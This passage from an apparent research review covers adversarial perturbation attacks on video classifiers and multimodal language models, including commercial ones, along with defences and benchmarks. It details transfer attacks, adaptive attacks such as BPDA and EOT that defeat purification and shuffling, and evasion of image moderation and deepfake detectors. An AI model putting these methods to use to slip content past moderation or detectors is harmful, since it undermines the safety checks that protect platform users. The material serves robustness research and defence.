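T is the number of frames, zₜ stands for the features of edited frame t, and cos is cosine similarity. Neighbouring frames normally have similar features, so a pair might have a similarity of 0.95 and add 0.05 to the sum. If the edit lowers that similarity to 0.40, the pair adds 0.60. Raising this loss makes the encoder represent a smooth movement as a series of loosely related pictures.

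The temporal loss added little. The researchers tested the terms on four systems that find when actions start and end. Without an attack, the systems' average accuracy score was about 50. The first term alone lowered it to 9.9. Adding the temporal loss lowered it to 9.1, while adding the contrastive term instead lowered it to 1.4. With all three terms, the score was 1.2.

These near-total failures depended on a close match between surrogate and target. Three of the four systems used an unchanged copy of the surrogate, VideoMAE, so the attacker had white-box access to a large part of each target. These three systems all scored below 0.5 after the attack. The fourth used a retrained copy of VideoMAE and still scored 4.1.

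The researchers also attacked three open video language models. They used 100 videos for each of three kinds of question, with a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255. The surrogate was generally part of the target's own visual system. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong, averaged over the three kinds.

| Target | Surrogate | TVA | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaVA | LanguageBind | 53.9% | 33.3% |
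| VideoChat2 | Q-Former | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | SigLIP | 61.4% | 59.1% |

TVA clearly beat the older attacks only on VideoLLaVA. The differences on the other two models are small enough to be due to chance. In a larger test on VideoLLaVA, TVA turned 79% of correct answers into wrong ones on questions that required distinguishing similar actions, but only 13% on questions about whether an object was present. The older attacks did about as well on the object questions.

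For commercial models, the researchers doubled the perturbation budget to ε = 16/255 and tested only questions about which action a video shows. The attack changed 48.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers to wrong ones, and 33.3% of GPT-5 mini's. These results are untargeted, since any wrong answer counted as a success. The surrogate model was SigLIP, which was trained on images and text, so the results are not evidence that attacks transfer from an open video model.

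Each percentage also has a margin of error of at least 9 percentage points either way, because it is based on at most 100 videos. The paper compares TVA with other attacks but not with random noise of the same strength. That comparison matters at a strength of 16 levels, because Pony and colleagues found that strong random flicker caused many errors by itself. Still, the results show that edits made without any queries can change a commercial model's answers about a video.

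### A network that makes the perturbations

TVA has to optimise a new perturbation for every video. CAVALRY-V instead trains a generator network that produces perturbations in a single pass, so perturbing a video several minutes long takes seconds. Zhang and colleagues trained the generator first on captioned pictures, then on questions about pictures, and finally on video frames.

The surrogate was InternVL-2.5, a small open model with one billion parameters. The generator learned to lower the probability of the correct answer and to change the features from the surrogate's visual encoder. It also learned to change the features from a separate, adversarially trained image classifier, because perturbations that affect such a classifier tend to transfer better. The budget was again ε = 16/255, and the attack was untargeted.

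The test videos lasted from 30 seconds to six minutes. A language model graded each written answer against a reference answer.

| Target | Original videos | Strongest rival attack | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| QwenVL-2.5 7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| InternVL-2.5 8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 |

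CAVALRY-V lowered Gemini's score by 13% and GPT-4.1 mini's by 10%. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 22.8%, measures how much further scores fell under CAVALRY-V than under the strongest rival attack, not how often the attack succeeded. For GPT-4.1 mini, the improvement was 5.9%, as its score fell by 0.18 points under CAVALRY-V and 0.17 under the rival attack.

These modest falls don't contradict the 48.8% for TVA on the same Gemini model. The TVA figure counts only action questions that the model had answered correctly, whereas Zhang and colleagues graded answers to many kinds of question, including some that the model could answer without the video. In one example, a model under attack mistook a Mercedes-Benz for a Fiat but still explained correctly what a non-Newtonian fluid is, because perturbing the frames doesn't remove knowledge the model already has.

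### Targeted attacks on still images

Researchers have studied attacks on images far more than attacks on video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) lists 65 studies of attacks and vulnerabilities, only four of which specifically target video. The survey leaves out preprints, so the real number is higher. In 2026, two groups reported high success rates for targeted attacks on current commercial models, but both groups attacked still images.

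Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target photographs. They edited each photograph so that its features moved towards those of the target and the target's caption, and away from those of its own caption. They used three versions of CLIP as surrogates.

Earlier attacks mostly used features from CLIP's last layer. Nie and colleagues also used several preceding layers, because these represent pictures in ways that other models are likely to share. They randomly switched off parts of the surrogates at each step and penalised edits that worked much better on one surrogate than on another. Both measures make an edit less likely to depend on the details of a single model.

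With an edit budget of ε = 16/255, the attack succeeded on an average of 77.1% of images across ten commercial models. Success means that the similarity rating was above 0.5. One of the older attacks in the same test succeeded only 0.6% of the time, so unrelated descriptions rarely pass this threshold by accident. Halving the budget to 8/255 reduced average success on six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%.

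More reasoning didn't reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high-effort reasoning. A model that starts from misleading visual features can reason carefully and still produce the wrong description. In image moderation, the attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate for unsafe images from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%.

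Wang and colleagues used five surrogates and a different method. Their attack begins with a coarse version of the target picture and adds finer detail in stages, so the edit captures the overall scene first. It also selects the layers and regions that seem most likely to transfer. The table compares the two attacks on still images at ε = 16/255.

| Target | Wang and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
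|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 81.6% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the test conditions. Both groups also tested an older method, MPCAttack, on Gemini 3.1, and it succeeded 62.5% of the time in one paper and 77.6% in the other. The prompt may also matter, because Wang and colleagues asked for one sentence of no more than 20 words, which leaves little room to mention both the original subject and the target.

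Similar attacks would plausibly work on video, since many video language models encode each sampled frame much like a photograph, but neither group tested this. The edits would have to survive the codec and any reduction in resolution, and the soundtrack might still match the original scene. If the attacker computed the perturbation separately for each frame, it could also flicker.

The computation would also take much longer. Wang and colleagues needed about 109 seconds per image on their hardware. At that speed, editing 60 known sampled frames would take 1.8 hours, and editing all 1,500 frames of a one-minute video at 25 fps would take about 46 hours. A generator like the one in CAVALRY-V would be much faster, but Zhang and colleagues trained it only to make answers wrong.

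## How robust are current classifiers, and which defences help?

Most attack papers test a few classifiers, and each paper uses its own rules, so it is hard to tell how vulnerable a typical model is. VCR-Bench, the test suite by Plinskiy and colleagues, tests classifiers against the same attacks. It includes 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences, and the published results cover 19 of the classifiers.

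The tests use 100 videos drawn at random from Kinetics-400. White-box attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8 levels (ε = 8/255) and take up to 20 steps, while black-box attacks can take up to 200. The suite records accuracy on unedited videos (clean accuracy), accuracy under attack, the attack success rate, several measures of visible distortion such as PSNR and SSIM, and the time and memory used.

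| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniFormerV2 | 86.73% | 68.89% | 26.98% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| TSN | 67.84% | 58.41% | 28.21% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

Clean accuracy is a weak predictor of robustness. UniFormerV2 has the highest clean accuracy of the 19 models, yet attacks succeed against it more often than against 13 of the others. Across all 19, the correlation between clean accuracy and attack success is only about −0.15.

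The best attacks also succeed more often than the averages suggest. Plinskiy and colleagues report results for seven attacks, each pooled over all models. Without a defence, five of them succeed on 87.5% to 93.0% of videos and the other two on only 9.6% and 12.6%. An attacker would choose one of the five, so the typical classifier fails about nine times in ten, rather than the average of two in three.

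### Did the attacks reach their targets?

Plinskiy and colleagues call these attacks targeted, but they don't define success. Judging by their numbers, any wrong label seems to have counted. If an attack had needed to produce a chosen label to succeed, some videos would have received a third label, neither the correct one nor the attacker's. These would have lowered the accuracy under attack without adding to the success rate.

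In all 19 rows, however, accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of failed attacks, to within rounding. For TAdaFormer, 79.96% × 50.50% = 40.38%. This means that no failed attack produced a third label, neither the true class nor the target, unless Plinskiy and colleagues calculated the last column from the other two. It is safest to read the success rates as untargeted.

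### Does pooling explain the differences?

TAdaFormer, which adapts its processing over time to the content of the video, resisted the attacks best. TSM, TSN and TPN, three older models that combine frames in simple ways, also did better than most. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that how a model combines evidence from different frames matters more for robustness than its size, accuracy or general type.

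The evidence for this is limited. TAdaFormer labelled about 80 of the 100 videos correctly, so the success rate of a single attack on those videos would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Averaging several attacks on the same videos narrows the margin only somewhat. The 19-point gap between TAdaFormer and UniFormerV2 is probably real, but the 5-point gap between TAdaFormer and TSM may be due to chance.

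The models also differ in much more than pooling, and no test varied pooling alone. The attacks on TAdaFormer used an average of 18.9 of their 20 permitted steps and made larger changes than those on most other models, so some of the failed attacks might have succeeded with more steps. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that longer attacks or larger budgets could change the ranking.

Nor is the weakness confined to Kinetics-400 or to classifiers: *From Pretrain to Pain* reports it across 24 video tasks.

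### Changing the video before analysis

The simplest defences alter the video before it reaches the classifier, aiming to damage the perturbation more than the picture. The table shows attack success rates from VCR-Bench, pooled over the models. I-FGSM takes repeated small steps along the gradient, MI-FGSM adds momentum to those steps, and the Korhonen attack comes from work on fooling software that rates image quality.

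| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Rotation | 79.4% | 67.5% | 16.8% |
| Cropping and resizing | 87.5% | 78.1% | 24.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 92.5% | 86.0% | 49.1% |
| Shuffling the frames | 92.8% | 88.0% | 66.3% |
| Mirroring | 92.6% | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| Temporal median | 94.6% | 93.1% | 87.8% |

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in its neighbourhood. If a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 levels from one pixel to the next, averaging three adjacent pixels shrinks it to less than 3 levels. Blur doesn't change a broad patch that is 8 levels brighter throughout, so an attacker who expects blur can use broader patterns.

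Rotation and resizing shift the picture relative to the pixel grid the attacker used to compute the perturbation, and they mix neighbouring pixels. Rotation was the best of these defences, but I-FGSM still succeeded against it on four in five videos.

A temporal median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value from a few neighbouring frames. If a pixel has the values 100, 175 and 101 in three successive frames, the filter returns 101, which removes the outlier. But if an attack has raised all three frames by 8 levels, the filter keeps the change. The filter also removes some real movement, which may be why attacks succeeded slightly more often with it than without it.

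The same filter should work much better against the pictures that Hosseini and colleagues inserted in 2017, since each lasted a single frame. But it would have to run on the full video, before frames are sampled. If the sampler had picked only inserted pictures, the middle value would come from an inserted picture too.

Plinskiy and colleagues don't list clean accuracy with each defence, but dividing accuracy under attack by the share of failed attacks gives an estimate. Clean accuracy is about 74% with no defence and stays there with mirroring, shuffling or resizing. It falls to about 70% with the median filter, 69% with rotation and 68% with blur.

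### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can often get around it. The clearest case is a defence that mirrors the video before classifying it. The attacker computes a perturbation for the mirrored video and then mirrors the result back, so the defence restores exactly the video that the attack was designed for.

In general, an adaptive attack treats the defence P and the classifier f as one model:

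F(X) = f(P(X))

The attacker then computes gradients through both. This fails if P has no useful gradient, as with a codec's rounding. In that case, the attacker can run the real defence to get the classifier's output, but compute the gradient as if the defence had returned the video unchanged. This method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), works because most defences return something close to their input.

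A defence can also obstruct an attacker by making a new random choice each time it runs, because a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next. The attacker can respond by averaging gradients over many choices, much as Hussain and colleagues did to make their attack survive compression. Researchers call this expectation over transformation (EOT).

Testing a defence without adaptive attacks can make it look far better than it is. Plinskiy and colleagues used adaptive attacks where they could compute or approximate the gradient, but their results table doesn't mark which attacks were adaptive. The large drops in the Korhonen column would be easier to explain if the Korhonen attack had ignored the defences.

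### Shuffling the frames

*Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* proposed shuffling a video's frames as a defence because many classifiers hardly rely on motion, while adversarial perturbations depend much more on frame order. Four classifiers still labelled 62% to 69% of videos correctly when every frame of a video was replaced with a copy of a single frame.

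The defence fills each position with a short run of frames from a random place nearby. It repeats this ten times and combines the predictions. The test used 1,900 videos that all four classifiers had labelled correctly, with perturbations of up to 4 levels.

| Classifier | Unedited, shuffled | Attacked, not shuffled | Attacked, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 0.3% | 94.1% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 2.3% | 89.1% |
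| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 8.3% | 70.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 1.8% | 37.6% |

X3D gained the least because a perturbation made for one frame also works on nearby frames, so moving it by a few frames does little to weaken the attack.

The paper also tested an EOT attack designed for the defence, and I3D kept an accuracy of 97.6%. Its suggested explanation is that there were too many possible orders for the attacker to cover. But this attack did worse than the one that ignored shuffling, which left I3D with 94.1%. An attacker who knows about the shuffling can always use the simpler attack, so the result suggests that the adaptive attack was poorly optimised rather than that the defence is strong.

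Later tests support that reading. *VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attacked a different classifier, NL, on 101 videos from UCF101. With shuffling, the classifier's accuracy was 84.1% against an attack that ignored the defence, 12.9% when the attacker used BPDA, and 5.9% when the attacker added EOT. In VCR-Bench, shuffling lowered the success rate of I-FGSM by only 0.2 percentage points.

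The original paper contains the basis for a simple way around shuffling. To study the role of timing, the researchers added the same pattern to every frame, and this alone cut I3D's accuracy to 17.9%. Shuffling can't move the pattern out of place, and random subsampling can't avoid it, because it is identical in every frame. The researchers didn't test their defence against it.

### Cleaning the video with a generative model

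Purification methods try to remove the perturbation. The most capable ones use a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures or video in small steps. The defence adds some noise to the incoming video to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. Because the model learned from ordinary videos, it tends to restore the scene without the perturbation. Adding too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, while adding too much destroys details that the classifier needs.

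VideoPure adapts this idea to video in three ways. First, it runs the model's own restoration steps backwards instead of adding random noise, and uses the noise predicted for the first frame in every frame. This keeps the frames consistent with each other. Second, it pushes the restored video away from the input to remove more of the perturbation, while using optical flow to keep neighbouring frames aligned. Third, it gives the classifier seven versions from different stages of the restoration and takes the most common label.

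Jiang and colleagues compared it with DiffPure, an earlier method for images that adds random noise, using the same video diffusion model for both. The table shows NL's accuracy on UCF101 with changes of up to 4 levels. DiffAttack, an attack built for diffusion defences, computes the gradient through the restoration in pieces to save memory.

| Defence | No attack | Attack ignores defence | BPDA | BPDA and EOT | DiffAttack |
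|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 99% | 8.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% | – |
| DiffPure | 94% | 88.2% | 72.3% | 39.6% | 65.4% |
| VideoPure | 96% | 94.1% | 100% | 97.0% | 89.1% |

JPEG compression did not help, as accuracy was 8.9% with or without it. VideoPure's 100% accuracy under BPDA can't be taken at face value. Accuracy was lower, at 94.1%, when the attacker didn't know about the defence, and 100% is higher than the accuracy on unedited videos. When Jiang and colleagues quadrupled the budget to 16 levels, accuracy under BPDA stayed at 100%, while the attack that ignored the defence cut it to 73.3%.

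Both patterns suggest that the attack relied on a misleading gradient. BPDA assumes that the defence returns something close to its input, but VideoPure moves its output away from the input by design. Jiang and colleagues also designed the voting step to make attacks get stuck. The defence may therefore stop current attacks but leave a weakness that a better attack could find.

The lowest accuracy across all the attacks is a fairer measure. For VideoPure with NL on UCF101, this was 55.4%, under an attack called TT, which combines gradients from several rearranged versions of the video and uses no knowledge of the defence. Across two classifiers and two video collections, VideoPure's lowest accuracies were 55% to 66% and DiffPure's were 40% to 54%. VideoPure is still better, but by less than the headline figures suggest. An attacker who could pick the best method for each video would reduce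 accuracy further.

The gain was smaller against transfer attacks. With changes of up to 16 levels, accuracy was 32.3% without a defence, 48.7% with DiffPure and 50.8% with VideoPure. VideoPure took 8.5 seconds to clean a 32-frame clip on a single graphics card, and DiffPure took 37.8 seconds. A large platform would probably have to reserve either defence for suspicious videos. VCR-Bench includes VideoPure as an option, but its published table of defences has no result for VideoPure.

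*FMVP* (2026) proposes a newer purification method based on flow matching, a relative of diffusion, and tests defences on 500 clips from each of two collections. It defines robust accuracy as the share of successfully attacked clips that purification restores to the correct label. Jiang and colleagues also count clips on which the attack failed, so the two papers' percentages aren't comparable.

### Training on attacked videos

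Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the video. At each training step, the developer computes an attack on the current model and then teaches the model to label the attacked video correctly:

min over θ of [ max over δ of L(X + δ, y) ], with ||δ|| ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's parameters, δ is the perturbation, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner part finds a damaging edit and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. If the inner attack takes ten steps, each training step needs roughly eleven times the usual computation, which is a serious drawback for video. Jiang and colleagues list two others: accuracy on unedited videos tends to fall, and the model may remain vulnerable to attacks it was not trained on.

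*Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* gives an example of the last problem. A mixture-of-experts model contains several networks, called experts, and a small router that selects which of them handles each video. The models in this paper had four experts and used one at a time. The paper's attack steers the router towards the expert it would normally be least likely to select, while also increasing the error of the whole model. The paper also introduces a training method, J-TLAT, that strengthens the router, the weak experts and the complete model in turn.

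The table shows accuracy on UCF101 with changes of up to 8 levels. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training method | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Joint attack on router and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 49.2% | 19.2% | 21.4% | 6.2% |
| AAT, an earlier method for video | 49.7% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| J-TLAT | 54.3% | 36.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% |

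The first two models had some resistance to familiar attacks and almost none to the new one. J-TLAT resisted all three attacks, but the joint attack favours it because its training used similar attacks. The AutoAttack result is better evidence of its robustness, though AutoAttack still made the model mislabel about 37% of the videos it could otherwise label correctly.

Fifty-four percent is also a modest accuracy on unedited videos. The comparison doesn't include the same model trained without attacks, so it is unclear how much the training with attacks lowered accuracy. In these experiments, any wrong label also counted as a success for the attacker.

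### Detecting attacks statistically

A service could also try to detect attacks without changing its classifier. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming examples with a reference set of clean ones. It measures how widely the classifier's features spread across the batch and how much each example's features vary when random noise is added to the input. Attacked examples often differ from clean ones on both measures because they tend to lie close to a boundary between labels.

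The method decides whether a difference is large enough by pooling the two sets, splitting them at random many times and measuring the difference each time. It raises an alarm only if the real difference exceeds 95% of the random ones. This limits false alarms to 5% if clean incoming examples resemble the reference set. A new camera or an unusual editing style could break that condition, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can set off the alarm.

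On still images, the method detected every batch of ten pictures attacked with changes of up to 4 levels. When the attacker also tried to hide the two signs, it detected 81.8% of batches of ten and 99.8% of batches of 20. Mixing in clean pictures hid the attack more effectively, and detection fell to 35.0% in batches of 50 with 80% clean pictures.

The frames of a video form a natural batch. Zhou and colleagues tested 65 successfully attacked videos from UCF101, treating 40 frames from each as a batch, and detected 53 of the videos (81.5%) with no false alarms. The videos came from only two classes, archery and applying eye makeup, and the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

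The reference frames also came from the attacked video's true class. A real service wouldn't know that class, and its classifier might return the label the attacker chose. If the service used a mixed reference set, an ordinary archery video could look unusual because all its frames show archery. The result is encouraging for a method designed for images, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform on a platform with thousands of subjects.

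### What would a guarantee require?

Every result so far depends on the attacks the researchers tried. A guarantee would have to cover every permitted edit, including those no known attack would find. There are too many to check one by one. If an attack can change each pixel value by up to 2 levels, most values have five options, so a single colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has about 5 to the power of 150,528 possible versions.

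*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for robustness in detectors of AI-generated political video. A detector scores each clip and flags it as generated if the score reaches a threshold. The *margin* is the distance between the score and the threshold. The *reach* is the furthest any permitted edit can move the score towards the threshold. A flagged clip stays flagged under every permitted edit exactly when its margin is at least as large as the reach.

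Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and a generated clip scores 3.0, so the margin is 1.0. If the worst permitted edit lowers the score by 0.7, the classifier still detects the clip. If it lowers the score by 1.3, an attacker can hide the clip. The worst edit is hard to find. Projected gradient descent might find an edit that lowers the score by 0.7 and miss another that lowers it by 1.3. A guarantee therefore needs a mathematical upper bound on how far any permitted edit can lower the score, and an attack gives only a lower bound.

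Cakiroglu and colleagues prove a limit below which pixel changes cannot alter one component, the motion vectors that some detectors read from compressed video. For each block of pixels, a codec stores the position of the best match in the previous frame, which is the one with the lowest average absolute difference. If an attacker changes each pixel in both frames by at most ε, each average difference changes by at most 2ε. The best match therefore stays the best if its difference was originally more than 4ε below the runner-up's.

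With a budget of one level, the lead must exceed 4 levels. Only 5% to 11% of blocks met this condition, and the median lead was 0.15 to 0.34. Detectors based on motion vectors had looked robust because gradients don't pass through a codec, but they also failed when Cakiroglu and colleagues searched for edits using the real codec.

Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for a whole classifier. The system adds different random noise to many copies of the video, labels each copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of the noisy copies get that label, no edit with an L2 size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 64 levels and p = 99%, the limit is about 149 levels.

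That limit is tiny for a video. Changing every value in a 16-frame clip of 224 by 224 pixels by one level gives an L2 size of about 1,550, ten times the limit. The noise also lowers accuracy even without an attack. In the frame-shuffling paper, smoothing cut I3D's accuracy from 100% to 77.9% on unedited videos chosen because the model had labelled them correctly.

### What the CivicBench detector achieves

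CivicBench contains 10,800 generated clips of invented politicians and 2,632 real clips of speeches, protests, briefings and legislatures. It tests *evasion* attacks, which make a generated clip pass as real, and *framing* attacks, which get a real clip flagged as fake. Because there are only two labels, any successful untargeted attack is also a successful targeted attack.

Cakiroglu and colleagues' own detector, Tau-Anchor, combines several of the ideas above. It starts from an image encoder that other researchers had trained on attacked pictures, and averages the encoder's features over 11 frames. The team then trained it further on attacked clips, both real and generated, with an extra term that pushes generated clips away from the threshold. The table compares it with an ordinary detector and the best earlier detector built to resist attacks. Each detector's threshold allows 5% false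 alarms on the full set of unedited real clips.

| Detector | Generated clips flagged, no attack | Flagged after evasion, 2 levels | Flagged after evasion, 4 levels | Real clips flagged after framing, 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector (CLIP features) | 36.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Best earlier resistant detector | 39.4% | at most 28.9% | at most 23.9% | 30.4% |
| Tau-Anchor | 77.9% | 66.8% | 58.5% | 14.1% |

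Tau-Anchor still flags about 86% of the generated clips it would normally catch when the attacker can change each value by 2 levels, and 75% at 4 levels. Framing causes fewer false alarms than the rate after the attack suggests, because 8% of the real clips in that test were already flagged before any attack.

Most of the improvement came from established methods. Ordinary adversarial training on the same encoder did about as well at 1 and 2 levels, and the new margin term helped mainly at 4. With the encoder unchanged and only a simple classifier added, the detector found just 18.2% of unedited generated clips.

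The attacks were adaptive and used full knowledge of the detector. Two further, stronger attacks broke only one more of 196 clips at 2 levels. In a separate test on another collection, an attacker who could change three frames by up to 32 levels each hid only 8% of the clips. These checks make a hidden weakness less likely but do not rule one out.

The attack's reach grew almost in proportion to its budget. For detectors on the robust encoder, raising the budget from 1 level to 4 multiplied the reach by 3.8 to 4.4. The results of an attack at 1 level can therefore be used to predict the share of clips that break at 4 levels, to within 11 percentage points. For STREAM, an ordinary detector, the typical clip would break at 0.08 levels, which is less than the smallest change a video file can store.

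Cakiroglu and colleagues also checked whether the edits survived an upload. After H.264 compression at default quality, 84% of the evasions that had beaten Tau-Anchor still worked, as did 74% of those against STREAM. Converting the video to a height of 360 pixels made more of them fail.
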